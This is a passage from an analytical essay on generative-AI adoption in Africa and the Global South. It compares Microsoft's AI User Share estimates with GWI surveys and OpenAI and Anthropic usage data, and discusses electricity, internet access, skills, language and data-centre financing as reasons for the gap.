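Because of pooling, Microsoft's table also gives Nigeria and Mali identical gains in every period, so it can't show whether AI is spreading quickly in Lagos and hardly at all in Bamako. Only the 17 countries with their own estimates are of much use for national trends, and those trends differ a good deal. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, adoption rose from 19.3% to 23.1% in South Africa, from 12.5% to 14.8% in Egypt, from 10.5% to 11.7% in Morocco, from 7.8% to 8.7% in Kenya and from 10.6% to 11.4% in Gambia.

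Adoption in Rwanda, which had the lowest figure in Africa throughout, rose from 6.0% to 7.2%. That 1.2-point gain is a relative increase of a fifth, about the same as South Africa's. The Central African group grew faster, from 7.0% to 8.7%, or by nearly a quarter. Adoption was therefore rising in the countries that were still below 10% in early 2026, but small gains on a low base leave them a long way behind.

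Microsoft published its figures for the second quarter on 21 September. A summary on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives no figures for African countries. It reports that AI use rose in almost every economy and that the average for the Global South reached 16.2%, up from 15.4% in the first quarter.

If West Africa followed the general trend, it moved further above 10%. Lesotho needed 0.2 points to reach 10%. Kenya and the Central African group each needed 1.3 points, more than either had gained in the first quarter, and the remaining countries needed more. The most likely count for mid-2026 is therefore 16 or 17 economies below 10%, just over a third of the total.

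Smith's claim has held up better as a comparison between African countries and others than as a claim about a fixed threshold. In the first quarter of 2026, South Africa was again the only African economy above the average for the Global South. Of the rest, Namibia came closest, at 15.1% against an average of 15.4%. As AI use grows everywhere, a country can pass 10% without catching up with other countries.

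Microsoft's figure for Kenya, 8.7%, should be one of the more reliable among the countries still below 10%, because Kenya is large and has its own estimate. It is also the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares it with a survey in which almost all Kenyan adults who were online said they had used an AI tool in the past month.

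## Why surveys find far more AI users in Africa

Kenya's 97.5% comes from GWI, a market research company that surveys internet users in 54 countries every quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, it asked them whether they had used an AI tool in the past month. DataReportal, which publishes statistics on internet use around the world, included the results in its mid-2026 report (Kemp, 2026). Kenya ranks first, ahead of the United Arab Emirates at 94.2% and Indonesia at 93.6%. The United States is at 71.5%, and Japan is the only country below half.

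Microsoft estimated AI adoption in Kenya at 8.1% for the second half of 2025. GWI's survey figure is twelve times as high. Press comparisons tend to use Microsoft's later estimate of 8.7%, but GWI did its interviews in 2025, so 8.1% is the closer match. Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* compares the two measures and concludes that they "aren't disagreeing so much as counting different things". That is partly right, but much of the gap remains even for ChatGPT, which both measures count.

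### How many Kenyans are online

GWI's figure is a percentage of internet users, while Microsoft's is a percentage of everyone aged 15 to 64. Multiplying GWI's figure by the share of Kenyans who are online puts the two on roughly the same base, but estimates of the share online differ by a factor of two.

GWI (2024) assumes that 69% of Kenyans aged 16 to 64 are online. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) puts the share at 48.0% of the whole population, or 27.4 million people, and the World Bank's *Internet users for Kenya* (2026) gives 35.0% for 2024. GWI's 69% amounts to about 22 million people, which fits within DataReportal's 27.4 million of all ages but exceeds the roughly 20 million implied by the World Bank's rate.

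The wording of survey questions also affects the results. In an older Pew Research Center study, 41% of Kenyans said they used the internet at least occasionally, but the share rose to 53% when it included people who owned a smartphone or used social media. Some people evidently use social media without thinking of it as the internet. GWI counts Kenyans as internet users if they use the internet or own a smartphone, which makes its figure high.

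DataReportal had also published a narrower figure in July 2025. *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (Kanali, 2025) reports that 42.1% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, again the highest share in the world. The table converts both survey figures to shares of all working-age Kenyans.

| Measure | If 69% are online | If 48% are online | If 35% are online |
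|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI tool, late 2025 (97.5% of those online) | 67% | 47% | 34% |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 report (42.1% of those online) | 29% | 20% | 15% |
| Microsoft's AI User Share, 2025 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The figures in the 48% and 35% columns are probably somewhat too low, because those rates are for the whole population, including young children. Even after counting people who are offline, GWI's figure for AI tools is still four to eight times Microsoft's.

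### What counts as AI

Kemp explains that GWI's question covers not just chatbots but also AI features in software such as Microsoft Office, Google Workspace and Canva. He estimates that 4.02 billion adults worldwide use AI in this broad sense and that generative AI platforms such as ChatGPT have 2.42 billion active users, though he warns that even the second figure may count some people more than once. In GWI's worldwide sample, 81.2% had used some form of AI in the past month and 31.2% had used ChatGPT, although the sample includes China, where ChatGPT isn't officially available.

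Answers about built-in AI are also likely to be unreliable. Khusoko, a Kenyan business site, reports a Media Council of Kenya survey in which 63% of people could not identify AI-generated content. People who can't recognise AI may not report using it, or may say they use it because they assume everything on their phone is AI.

For Kenya, the figure is 97.5% for any AI tool but 42.1% for ChatGPT alone. Some of that gap must be due to timing, since the ChatGPT figure is older and use was growing. ChatGPT is also only one of the 19 services Microsoft counts, so a survey question covering all 19 would have produced a higher figure than 42.1%.

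The ChatGPT figure is still two to four times Microsoft's estimate, depending on how many Kenyans are online. Neither the denominator nor the definition of AI can explain this remaining gap, so it must come from whom GWI interviews, how they answer, or AI use that Microsoft doesn't detect.

### Paid panels and missing phones

GWI recruits respondents through companies that keep panels of people who answer surveys for money, vouchers or loyalty points. Its 2024 description of its methods gives a Kenyan sample of 1,000 people per quarter, who answer in English on their phones. GWI sets quotas for age, sex and education so that the sample resembles the online population in those respects.

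With 1,000 respondents, chance would move a result of 97.5% by only about one percentage point. Selection is a bigger worry. A Kenyan who fills in English-language questionnaires on a phone for small rewards is probably more at ease online than a neighbour of the same age and schooling who doesn't, and quotas can't correct for that. Face-to-face surveys give a different picture of ordinary phone users. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, draws on such surveys in 15 countries in 2024, including Kenya, and notes that some people don't know about many of the things they could do online.

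GWI's panel doesn't produce high numbers everywhere, though. In its latest data, 82.3% of internet users aged 16 to 24 in Morocco had used ChatGPT in the past month, but only 31.9% in Ghana. GWI surveys both countries by phone, with samples as small as Kenya's. Ghana's figure would be hard to explain if respondents were saying yes to everything.

Microsoft's estimate has the opposite problem, because it starts from Windows computers, which hardly any Kenyans use to go online. In the third quarter of the 2025/26 financial year, 98.2% of Kenyan internet users went online by smartphone, 5.8% by laptop and 0.6% by desktop, according to Communications Authority figures cited by Khusoko. Even on GWI's generous estimate of how many people are online, at most 4.4% of working-age Kenyans used a laptop or desktop to go online. If all of them used AI, about half of Microsoft's 8.7% for early 2026 would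 still have to be people using AI on phones, which Microsoft infers rather than observes.

A comparison with South Africa shows that much of the disagreement about Kenya's rank comes from different estimates of how many Kenyans are online. The Citizen's *Kenya ranked the world's top user of ChatGPT* gives South Africa's share from the same July 2025 report as 34.3% of internet users. GWI assumes that 82% of working-age South Africans are online, so about 28% of them would have used ChatGPT, almost the same as Kenya's 29%. Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025 were 19.3% for South Africa and 7.8% for Kenya. If the World Bank is right that only 35% of Kenyans are online, Kenya's survey figure falls to 15%, and the gap between the two countries is roughly the same in both sources.

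None of these sources shows how much of the remaining gap is due to the panel and how much to Microsoft's method. For Kenya to be below 10%, fewer than 29% of its internet users could be using generative AI if 35% of Kenyans are online, or fewer than 15% if 69% are online. GWI's figure for ChatGPT use would then have to be at least about one and a half times the true figure in the first case and almost three times in the second, assuming that every Kenyan who uses a chatbot uses ChatGPT. Any who use only other chatbots would make the overstatement larger. An overstatement by half is quite possible with a paid panel, but Kenya was more likely above 10% than below it in 2025.

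This is a problem for Microsoft's figure for Kenya, but it doesn't show that most of Africa was above 10%. In Africa, GWI covers only Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa, which are among the continent's larger and better-connected markets. Kemp suggests that internet users in the countries GWI leaves out may be even keener on AI than average, because people in less-developed economies tend to report more use. But panels in these six countries are weak evidence about the rest of the continent.

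### Would more Africans use AI if they were online?

Africa looks much less far behind when Microsoft's researchers count only people who are online. In Zambia, for example, 12% of working-age people use AI, but only about 34% of the population is online. Dividing the first figure by the second puts AI use among those online at 34%.

Misra and colleagues then took the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, ranging from 27% to 61%, among the 111 that have their own estimates. AI User Share averaged 9% in these 15, against 17% across all 111. Among people online, however, it averaged 23% in the 15 and 20% in the other economies. The researchers concluded that the main barrier was access, "not a lack of demand among those already online". If people in poor countries take up AI as readily as anyone else once they are connected, connecting more of them should produce many more users, which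 the researchers call latent demand.

The low-access economies' lead of 23% to 20% depends on how the countries are averaged. A simple average of the figures in the paper's appendix gives about 21% for the 15 economies with the lowest access and 23% for the others. Weighting the figures by population gives averages close to the published ones. With that weighting, Pakistan, where 33% of those online use AI, makes up about a third of the low-access group. Without Pakistan, the group's average would be about 18%, below the 20% for the others.

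A weaker version of the finding still holds. Seven of the 15 economies with the lowest access in the appendix are in Africa: Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Gambia, Kenya, Lesotho, Zimbabwe and Rwanda. AI use among people online in these seven averages 22%, about the same as elsewhere.

Part of that similarity may come from dividing AI use by the internet rate, because the two cover different populations. Microsoft measures AI use among people aged 15 to 64, but the internet rate covers everyone. Young children who are offline lower the internet rate, which makes AI use among connected people look higher. This error should be largest in African countries, which have the highest shares of children. Errors in the internet rate also change the result. Microsoft's figure of 22% for AI use among connected Kenyans implies that 36% of Kenyans are online. Using GWI's internet rate of 69% would lower it to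 11%.

Pooled regional estimates make the problem much worse, as the implausible figure for Uganda showed. Ghana and Burkina Faso have the same AI User Share, but because far more people are online in Ghana, that share becomes 13% of the connected population there and 48% in Burkina Faso. Burundi's 55% has the same cause. Misra and colleagues rightly left pooled countries out of their comparison of the 15, but doing so also removed most of the poorest countries in Africa.

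Even perfect data wouldn't fully support the inference to latent demand, because people who are online in a poor country aren't typical of those who aren't. Research ICT Africa's *After Access 2022* (2025), which draws on a household survey, found that internet access in Kenya is notably lower among people with little education or income. The third of Zambians who are online probably include most of the country's students and office workers. About 90% of French people are online, so comparing Zambian internet users with French ones means comparing a fairly select group with nearly everybody. The best-educated third of French people surely use AI at a higher rate than the 45% that Microsoft reports for all French people online.

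If another third of Zambians came online and used AI as much as those already there, Zambia's share would double to about 24%. If the newcomers used it half as much, perhaps because of the weaker digital skills that Misra and colleagues warn of, the share would reach about 18%. In this example, access would still help a great deal, but it would not by itself bring Zambia level with richer countries.

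The World Bank's data fit less well with the idea that access is the main barrier. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones in May 2025, and eight times as many as in lower-middle-income ones. These figures count visits rather than people, so a few heavy users in rich countries could account for some of the difference. Website data may also miss many people who use ChatGPT's phone app. But if the same share of internet users used ChatGPT in high-income and low-income countries, their habits would have to differ enormously to produce a ratio of nearly 50. Most low-income African countries are also missing from Microsoft's comparison.

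### Surveys that include people who are offline

A nationally representative survey in South Africa can show what online polls miss. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports on questions about AI in the 2024/25 South African Social Attitudes Survey, which had more than 3,000 participants, according to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025). The survey found that 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little about it, according to Stuff, which ran the same article.

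Only about a fifth of South Africans are offline. Even if none of them had heard of AI, roughly one South African in six would be online and not know what AI was. Connecting the rest of the country wouldn't by itself make these people AI users. But some of them may already use AI inside other software without knowing the term, and awareness has probably risen since the survey.

Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, publishes far higher figures. Press Portal's *New Report Finds Strong Growth In AI Use Among SA Adults* (2026) reports a Google survey in South Africa in which 70% of adults "in the country" had used an AI chatbot. WeeTracker's *AI Is Eating Nigeria Faster Than Expected Amid Comforts And Concerns* (2026) gives 88% for Nigeria, from a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos. The headline of an article on an earlier South African round, Creamer Media's *South African online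 population expresses optimism about AI*, shows that the poll describes internet users. Later reports omit the word "online" and so present a share of internet users as a share of the whole country.

Knowing about AI is also different from using it. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a survey of several countries, people in Cameroon and France reported the least familiarity with generative AI. But Microsoft ranks France among the heaviest users in the world and puts adoption in Cameroon below 10%.

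### What AI companies can see

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, record actual use on phones as well as computers, but neither publishes the share of a country's people who use its chatbot. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, ranks countries by messages sent per person. A country can rise in this ranking because more people use ChatGPT or because the same people send more messages.

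OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that Tanzania rose from 102nd to 96th in the first quarter of 2026. *From asking to doing* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that use in parts of Africa grew faster in the second quarter than in other parts of the world. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows that some of the fastest growth in weekly users since 2023 has been in Africa, but it measures each region against its own starting point. Rapid growth from a very small base is compatible with an adoption rate below 10%.

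Anthropic's *Economic Index* compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two match. Singapore scores 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2, so Singaporeans use Claude 23 times as much per working-age person. In Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025, the share of people using AI in Singapore is less than seven times Nigeria's pooled estimate. Claude is only one product, and perhaps an unusual one, but the comparison suggests Nigeria is further behind in how much people use AI than in how many have tried it.

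*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In all four countries, most use was personal, and coursework was about as common as work. The volunteers may not be typical, but their conversations show how they use ChatGPT day to day, which adoption rates don't measure.

### Which figure to use

Smith's claim was about the whole population, so a figure for internet users can't refute it until someone converts it to a share of the population. For Kenya, the result depends heavily on the rate of internet use. Microsoft's index is the only one of these sources that estimates the share of the population using AI for most African countries, and despite its faults it remains the best starting point for comparisons across the continent. GWI's broad question is better suited to a company that wants to know whether its online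 customers have come across AI. Its ChatGPT question is more useful for checking Microsoft's estimates, because both cover the same product. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data are the better guide to how heavily people use AI.

For any single country, a household survey that includes people who are offline would be better than any of these. Research ICT Africa, a think tank, has added questions to its national surveys of Kenya and Rwanda on how often people use AI and for what. It reported in *After Access surveys* (2026), published in June, that it had finished collecting data in Kenya and would release the results later in the year. They should show much more reliably whether fewer than one in ten Kenyans use AI.

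## Is the gap between rich and poor countries growing, and where does it arise?

Microsoft's figure for one country can be badly wrong, as Kenya's may be, but its averages for billions of people still show roughly the direction of change. Smith told the Forum in January 2026 that the gap between North and South was widening. Microsoft has since updated its averages for both groups twice.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
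|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first three rows come from Microsoft's May 2026 report. The last row comes from the Thai news site RYT9's article (2026) on the September release, and IT之家 gives the same two averages.

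Smith was right that the gap was growing in percentage points, and it still is. It grew by more than a quarter in about a year. But the ratio hardly changed, as people in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely a year later.

Both descriptions are correct, because the same percentage growth adds more points to a higher starting level. If AI use had grown by 25% in both groups, the North would have gained 5.7 points and the South 3.3, and the gap would have widened from 9.8 to about 12.3 points. Actual growth was 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so most of the widening comes from the North's higher starting level.

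Microsoft wrote in January that adoption had grown "almost twice as fast" in the North, based on gains of 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South. In relative terms, growth was nearly the same, at 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. In the first quarter of 2026, the North grew faster on both measures, with relative growth of 11% against 9%. In the second quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7%, but Microsoft rounds its averages to a tenth of a point, and rounding alone could reverse that order.

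Percentage-point and relative increases are easy to confuse. IT-Online (2026), a South African technology site, reported that AI use in the country had increased "by 2%", from 21.1% to 23.1%. That is an increase of two percentage points, or a relative increase of more than 9%.

The averages also cover very mixed groups of countries. RYT9 gives the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand as examples of the North. These examples match the United Nations trade body's list of developed economies, which leaves out the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. If Microsoft uses the same list, its South includes these two countries, which have the highest AI use in the world.

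Small countries have little effect on the South's average. China and India affect it far more, and together they outweigh all of Africa. Africa's average, calculated earlier from Microsoft's country table, rose from about 9.7% in late 2025 to 10.6% in early 2026. The gap between Africa and the North grew from 15 to 17 percentage points, and the ratio of the North's average to Africa's rose from about 2.5 to 2.6. Africa kept pace with the rest of the South, but from a lower level.

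### Delay or exclusion?

A widening gap doesn't have to mean that poor countries will stay behind. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most people who want them have them. A simple version, with invented numbers, is:

share using AI in year *t* = 60% / (1 + e^(−0.4 × (*t* − 6)))

Adoption levels off at 60%, and the 0.4 sets how fast it rises. The leading country reaches half that level, 30%, in year 6. The table adds a second country that follows the same curve two years later.

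| Year | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.3% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 5.0% | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 18.6% | 10.1% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 30.0% | 18.6% | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 41.4% | 30.0% | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 49.9% | 41.4% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 55.0% | 49.9% | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The follower is two years behind throughout and ends up at the same level, but the gap widens for seven years, to nearly 12 points, before it starts to close. At this stage, we would expect the gap in points to widen even if the South were certain to catch up, so the widening is poor evidence of lasting exclusion.

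The ratio of the North's adoption to the South's is more worrying, because it hasn't fallen in Microsoft's data. On the curve, it falls from the start because growth slows first in the leading country. The North's rise from 22.9% to 28.8% would take about a year on this curve, and a follower that started that year at 13.1%, as the South did, would finish it at 17.7%. The South reached only 16.2%. Assuming that adoption levels off at 60% doesn't explain the difference, since a follower would still have reached 17.0% on a curve that levels off at 100%.

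So the South has grown somewhat more slowly than a simple delay would imply. The evidence for this is thin, because it covers little more than a year and Microsoft infers most phone use. A constant error would distort the trend less than the level, but nobody outside Microsoft can check whether the errors are constant.

Measuring the lag in years would be a better test than measuring the gap in percentage points or as a ratio. At its pace over the past year, the South would reach 22.9% in late 2028, about three and a half years after the North did. A steady or shrinking lag after that would look like delay, while a lag that grew at higher levels of adoption would look like exclusion, as would adoption levelling off at 25% in the South while the North went on to 50%.

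AI use is already growing faster in some poorer countries than in the North. In its May report, Microsoft listed the fifteen economies where AI use had grown most in relative terms since the first half of 2025. It rose 31% in Laos and 25% in both Vietnam and Cambodia, compared with 20% in the North as a whole. Twelve of the fifteen are in Asia and none is in Africa.

At a summit in India in February 2026, Smith noted that 700 million people still lacked electricity 144 years after the first power plant opened in Manhattan (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Brad Smith*, 2026). His precedent points towards exclusion, because a delay that long is hard to tell apart from exclusion, at least for the people who live through it.

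Recent progress on electricity is not reassuring either. SEforALL, an international organisation that promotes energy access, reports in *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* (2026) that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. Population growth absorbed most of the gains, as SEforALL (2026) explains in a separate post. At 11.5 million a year, it would take 57 years to reach the remaining 655 million. SEforALL expects even slower progress, with 644 million people still without power in 2030.

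AI may spread much faster than electricity among people who already have a phone and a signal, since they need no new wires to use a chatbot, but it can't outpace electricity among people without power.

### From electricity to AI use

Smith has long argued that the basics must come before AI. At Davos in 2024 he said that talking about AI all the time did the Global South "a tremendous disservice". GZERO Media's *AI for all leave no one behind says Microsoft's Brad Smith* reports that he wanted to close the divides in electricity, broadband and devices first, "and then you can close the AI divide on top of it." In the later panel described in GZERO Media's *Bringing AI tech, trust, and talent to the world*, the order was power, connectivity, then skills, and devices were no longer included.

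Microsoft's May report gives the share of people in the North and the South who have electricity, use the internet, have basic digital skills and use generative AI. Dividing the North's share by the South's gives a ratio at each stage, and dividing each ratio by the one before shows how much that step adds to the gap.

| Stage | North | South | Ratio so far | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
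| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 | × 1.10 |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 | × 1.24 |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 | × 1.06 |
| AI use | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 | × 1.23 |

The four factors in the last column multiply to 1.79. Internet access is the largest, which supports Misra and colleagues' view that access is the main barrier. But the factor for the last step, from having digital skills to using AI, is almost as large, and none of Smith's three basics can explain it. If everyone who uses AI also has all three basics, then 39% of people with digital skills use AI in the North and 32% in the South.

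If the South caught up with the North in electricity, internet access and skills, and still 32% of its skilled people used AI, its AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 22.4%. That would close about 7 points of the 12.1-point gap. Other factors would have to explain the remaining 5, such as cost, language, the kind of work people do or whether they see any use for a chatbot.

The skills step looks surprisingly small, given that Smith puts skills near the centre of his policy. It also has the least reliable data. Microsoft cites an International Telecommunication Union statistic on "internet users with basic information and data literacy skills", but its chart presents the percentages as shares of the whole population.

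If they are really shares of internet users, the skills step would multiply the ratio by 1.45 instead of 1.06. The last step would then reverse, with 49% of skilled people in the South using AI against 44% in the North, and the basics would explain more than the whole gap. Misra and colleagues drew a similar chain, but they used a World Bank index of digital adoption published in 2016 as a stand-in for skills, so their chain doesn't help settle which reading is right.

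The other figures don't match perfectly either. The internet data are for 2024 and the AI data for 2026. The AI figures cover people aged 15 to 64, while the electricity and internet figures include children. Microsoft calculates AI use partly from a country's number of computers and amount of phone traffic, so its estimates would partly follow internet access even if people were equally interested in AI everywhere. The factors are good enough to show that internet access matters a lot, but not to show whether skills or the last step matters more.

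How much of the gap is attributed to each step also depends on the order of the steps. Someone who lacks electricity, a phone and schooling is counted as lost at the electricity step because it comes first, but connecting their house to the grid would still leave them without a phone or schooling.

At Davos, González Laya gave separate worldwide totals for people without electricity, internet access and digital skills, GZERO Media reported. These groups overlap, so adding the totals would count many people two or three times. Her figure of three billion people without internet access is also high compared with DataReportal's mid-2026 estimate of 2.2 billion, which Reframed cites. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) puts the number who lack the basics at "nearly four billion". That is close to the estimate from the chain, in which roughly half the world's people lack at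 least one of the three.

In May Microsoft wrote that the "widening divide reflects" poor access to electricity, internet and skills, and RYT9 reports that the company gave the same reasons in September. These barriers can explain why the South is behind, but they don't explain why the gap grew in 2025 and 2026 unless access in the South got worse relative to the North, and Microsoft offers no evidence that it did. Similar growth rates from unequal starting levels are enough to explain most of the widening.

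### Electricity and internet access in Africa

Electricity matters much more in Africa than in the South as a whole. Of the 655 million people worldwide without electricity, more than 560 million live in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026). Mwangi (2026) notes in *Sub-Saharan Africa now accounts for 86% of Global electricity access deficit* that the region's share was only 49% in 2010.

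This rise is partly because other regions connected most of their people who lacked electricity. Africa has also connected 453 million people since 2010, by SEforALL's count. The *Africa Sustainable Development Goal 7 Report* (2026), from the African Union's energy commission, AFREC, shows that the share of Africans with electricity rose from 51% in 2017 to 61% in 2023.

Even so, the 61% of Africans with electricity is far below the 88.9% for the South as a whole. The North's 98.1% is about 1.6 times Africa's share, and AI use in the North is about 2.6 times the African average. In a chain like Microsoft's, where the factors multiply, electricity would account for about half of the difference, because 1.6 times 1.6 is roughly 2.6. For the South as a whole, it accounts for about a sixth.

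Half is probably too high an estimate of what electricity alone would achieve, because many people without it are also poor and live in rural areas with weak mobile coverage. Some people without power at home also charge a phone at a shop or a neighbour's house. On the other hand, Microsoft refers to "reliable electricity", but access statistics generally don't measure how many hours a day the power works, so a household with frequent power cuts can still count as having access.

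Internet access is just as uneven. Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that only 27% of people in low-income countries, many of which are in Africa, have reliable access. Even if those people used AI at the same rate as internet users in the North, about 31%, only 8% of the population would be using it. AI use in such countries can hardly pass 10% until more people get online, even if skills or chatbots improve.

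### Cost and language

Cost affects most stages in Microsoft's chain, though it isn't a separate stage. A family may live under a power line but be unable to pay for a connection, or have mobile coverage but no money for a smartphone. It is accurate to count such people as lacking electricity or internet access, but building more infrastructure would not necessarily help them. Misra and colleagues recommend making internet access more affordable as well as more widespread.

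Microsoft discusses the price of the chatbot itself more than any other part of the cost. In its January report, the company argues that DeepSeek spread in Africa because it is free and requires no credit card or paid upgrade. It estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. But ChatGPT has a free version too, and Microsoft also credits the Chinese firms' partnerships with telecom companies. The figures show that many African users chose DeepSeek, but not how many would otherwise have used no AI.

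The cost of mobile data probably doesn't keep heavy internet users away from chatbots, since text uses much less data than video. It may matter a great deal to someone who buys data in small amounts and saves it for messages to family. For people who aren't online at all, the price of a phone probably matters more than the cost of data.

Language could be part of the unexplained last step. In his February speech, Smith said that AI was not yet as effective in other languages as in English. Microsoft's best evidence that this affects adoption comes from South Korea. The model behind the free version of ChatGPT once scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, scored 75, and GPT-5, launched in August 2025, scored 100. AI use rose from 25.9% of working-age Koreans in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later.

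Microsoft names three causes of South Korea's growth in AI use and doesn't separate their effects. AI models got better at Korean, the government adopted a national AI strategy in the same months, and ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli became a craze in April 2025. Japan's growth also followed large improvements in how well models handle Japanese, but new national policies were introduced there around the same time too.

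The lesson may not carry over easily to Africa. South Koreans already had electricity, fast internet and digital skills, so AI models' better Korean removed one of the last obstacles. Korean also has plenty of text for training AI models, as Microsoft acknowledges, while many African languages have very little.

Microsoft does cite a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, on which models have improved quickly. But Microsoft reports only the average across all 14, most of which are major languages such as Chinese, Spanish and German. Models could improve a good deal on that average without getting much better in Yoruba. Several of the other languages, among them Arabic, French and Portuguese, are widely used in Africa, so language is a smaller barrier for educated Africans than for people who speak only a local language.

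### South Africa as a test

South Africa looks at first like a counterexample to this account. Reframed reports that 79.6% of South Africans were online but only 23.1% used AI in early 2026. It argues that Microsoft's explanation is hard to reconcile with the country's infrastructure, since nearly 99% of mobile connections there run on 3G or better and the median mobile download speed was 66 megabits per second at the end of 2025.

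But a difference of 56 points isn't unusual. In the North, 90.1% of people are online and 27.5% use AI, a difference of 63 points. Dividing the share who use AI by the share who are online gives about 29 AI users for every hundred people online in South Africa, 31 in the North and 23 in the South.

South Africa fits the pattern closely. It has 79.6% of its people online. On a straight line between the averages for the South and the North, a country with that share would have about 22% of its people using AI, and South Africa has 23.1%. This supports the idea that internet access explains much of the difference between countries. In South Africa, as in the North, most people with access still don't use AI.

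Reframed's own explanation is habit. South African internet users already spend almost nine and a half hours a day online, including over three and a half on social media, so they have little time left for a chatbot. This might explain why people use AI for only a few minutes, but Microsoft's measure is meant to count anyone who uses it at all, and people who are online for nine hours have time to try a chatbot once. They also spend some of those hours on WhatsApp, where Microsoft can't see whether they are using Meta's assistant. A simpler explanation, suggested by the national survey described earlier, is that many people don't know what AI is or what they would do with it.

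Habits can change quickly, though. TikTok now reaches 64.8% of South African adults, and Reframed says it grew from nothing to that share in roughly three years on the same phones and networks.

South Africa ranks 46th among 147 economies, which puts it in the top third of the table, not the bottom third as Reframed says. The gap between North and South grew by 1.5 points in the first quarter of 2026, which is less than South Africa's own gain of 2.0 points, although Reframed says it was more.

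### Income

Richer countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and income per person, which is very strong for a comparison of more than a hundred countries. Part of that correlation comes from their method, as explained earlier.

The correlation between income and AI use across countries doesn't show that income causes AI use, because it can't separate the effect of income from the effects of other differences between rich and poor countries. Electricity, internet access and digital skills are all closely related to income, as the researchers' charts show, and rich countries usually have better schools and more office jobs too.

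AI use also varies widely between countries with similar incomes. In the first half of 2025, 25.4% of people in Jordan used AI, but only 11.7% did in Indonesia, which is slightly richer. Japan, with more than seven times Jordan's income per person, was at 16.7%. A year later Japan had reached 24.7%, and its income can't have risen nearly enough to explain that.

Smith makes a bolder causal claim in the other direction, from technology to wealth. In his February speech, he said the economic divide between North and South was the result, "more than anything else, of a technology divide" created by unequal access to electricity. That may be partly true, although countries also lack power plants because they are poor. Today's AI figures can't support the same claim about AI, because rich countries were rich long before chatbots existed.

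Stronger evidence would come from following African districts before and after they get electricity or a mobile network, and comparing them with similar districts that still lack them. Microsoft's index can't be used for this in most of the continent, because 29 African countries don't even have their own national figure.

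## Who would pay for Africa's power and data centres

More Africans would use AI if they had electricity and internet access, but someone has to pay for both. Smith's plan to attract the money starts with African governments using AI in their own work and moving public services to the cloud, which means running them on computers rented from a company such as Microsoft. This would "create the demand that will energize more free market investment," he said in the clip GZERO Media published about Africa's AI future.

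Neighbouring countries would then combine their demand. A data centre in Kenya, for example, could serve several East African countries, and that many customers could attract private money for the building and its power supply. If governments don't coordinate like this, Smith warned, the capital "will flow from China". He expected China to extend its Belt and Road programme, which finances railways and ports abroad, into AI infrastructure, chips and data.

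Combining customers in this way, or demand aggregation, makes sense when most of the cost is fixed. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million a year to finance and run (all numbers here are invented). Kenya's public bodies would buy $40 million of computing a year and four neighbouring governments $15 million each, so the data centre would need all five countries to cover its costs. If two of the neighbours later decide to store their data at home, the project is short by $30 million a year and someone has to bear the loss. Investors therefore want to know who has promised to buy, as well as how much demand there might be.

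### The panel's replies

Masiyiwa thought the obstacle was investment. He asked the panel not to treat AI as a "magic bullet" and said Africa would take money from whoever offered it, so "people shouldn't complain when China does the investment." GZERO presents Smith as agreeing with him, and both men did expect China to step in. But Smith wants governments to create demand to attract investment, while Masiyiwa wants the investment first. Masiyiwa's company, Cassava, builds data centres and needs money for them, so he had an interest in his answer, as Smith did in his own.

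Bremmer said China was already investing in universities, energy and infrastructure together, which would give it a long-term advantage. If so, a Western company that offers only a data centre is competing with a much broader package.

Sunak pointed out that cheap open-source models, which anyone can download and run, are already spreading AI. He asked what the West could offer countries that can't afford its proprietary systems. Data centres therefore look less central to AI adoption, since people were taking up AI before anyone had built one for them.

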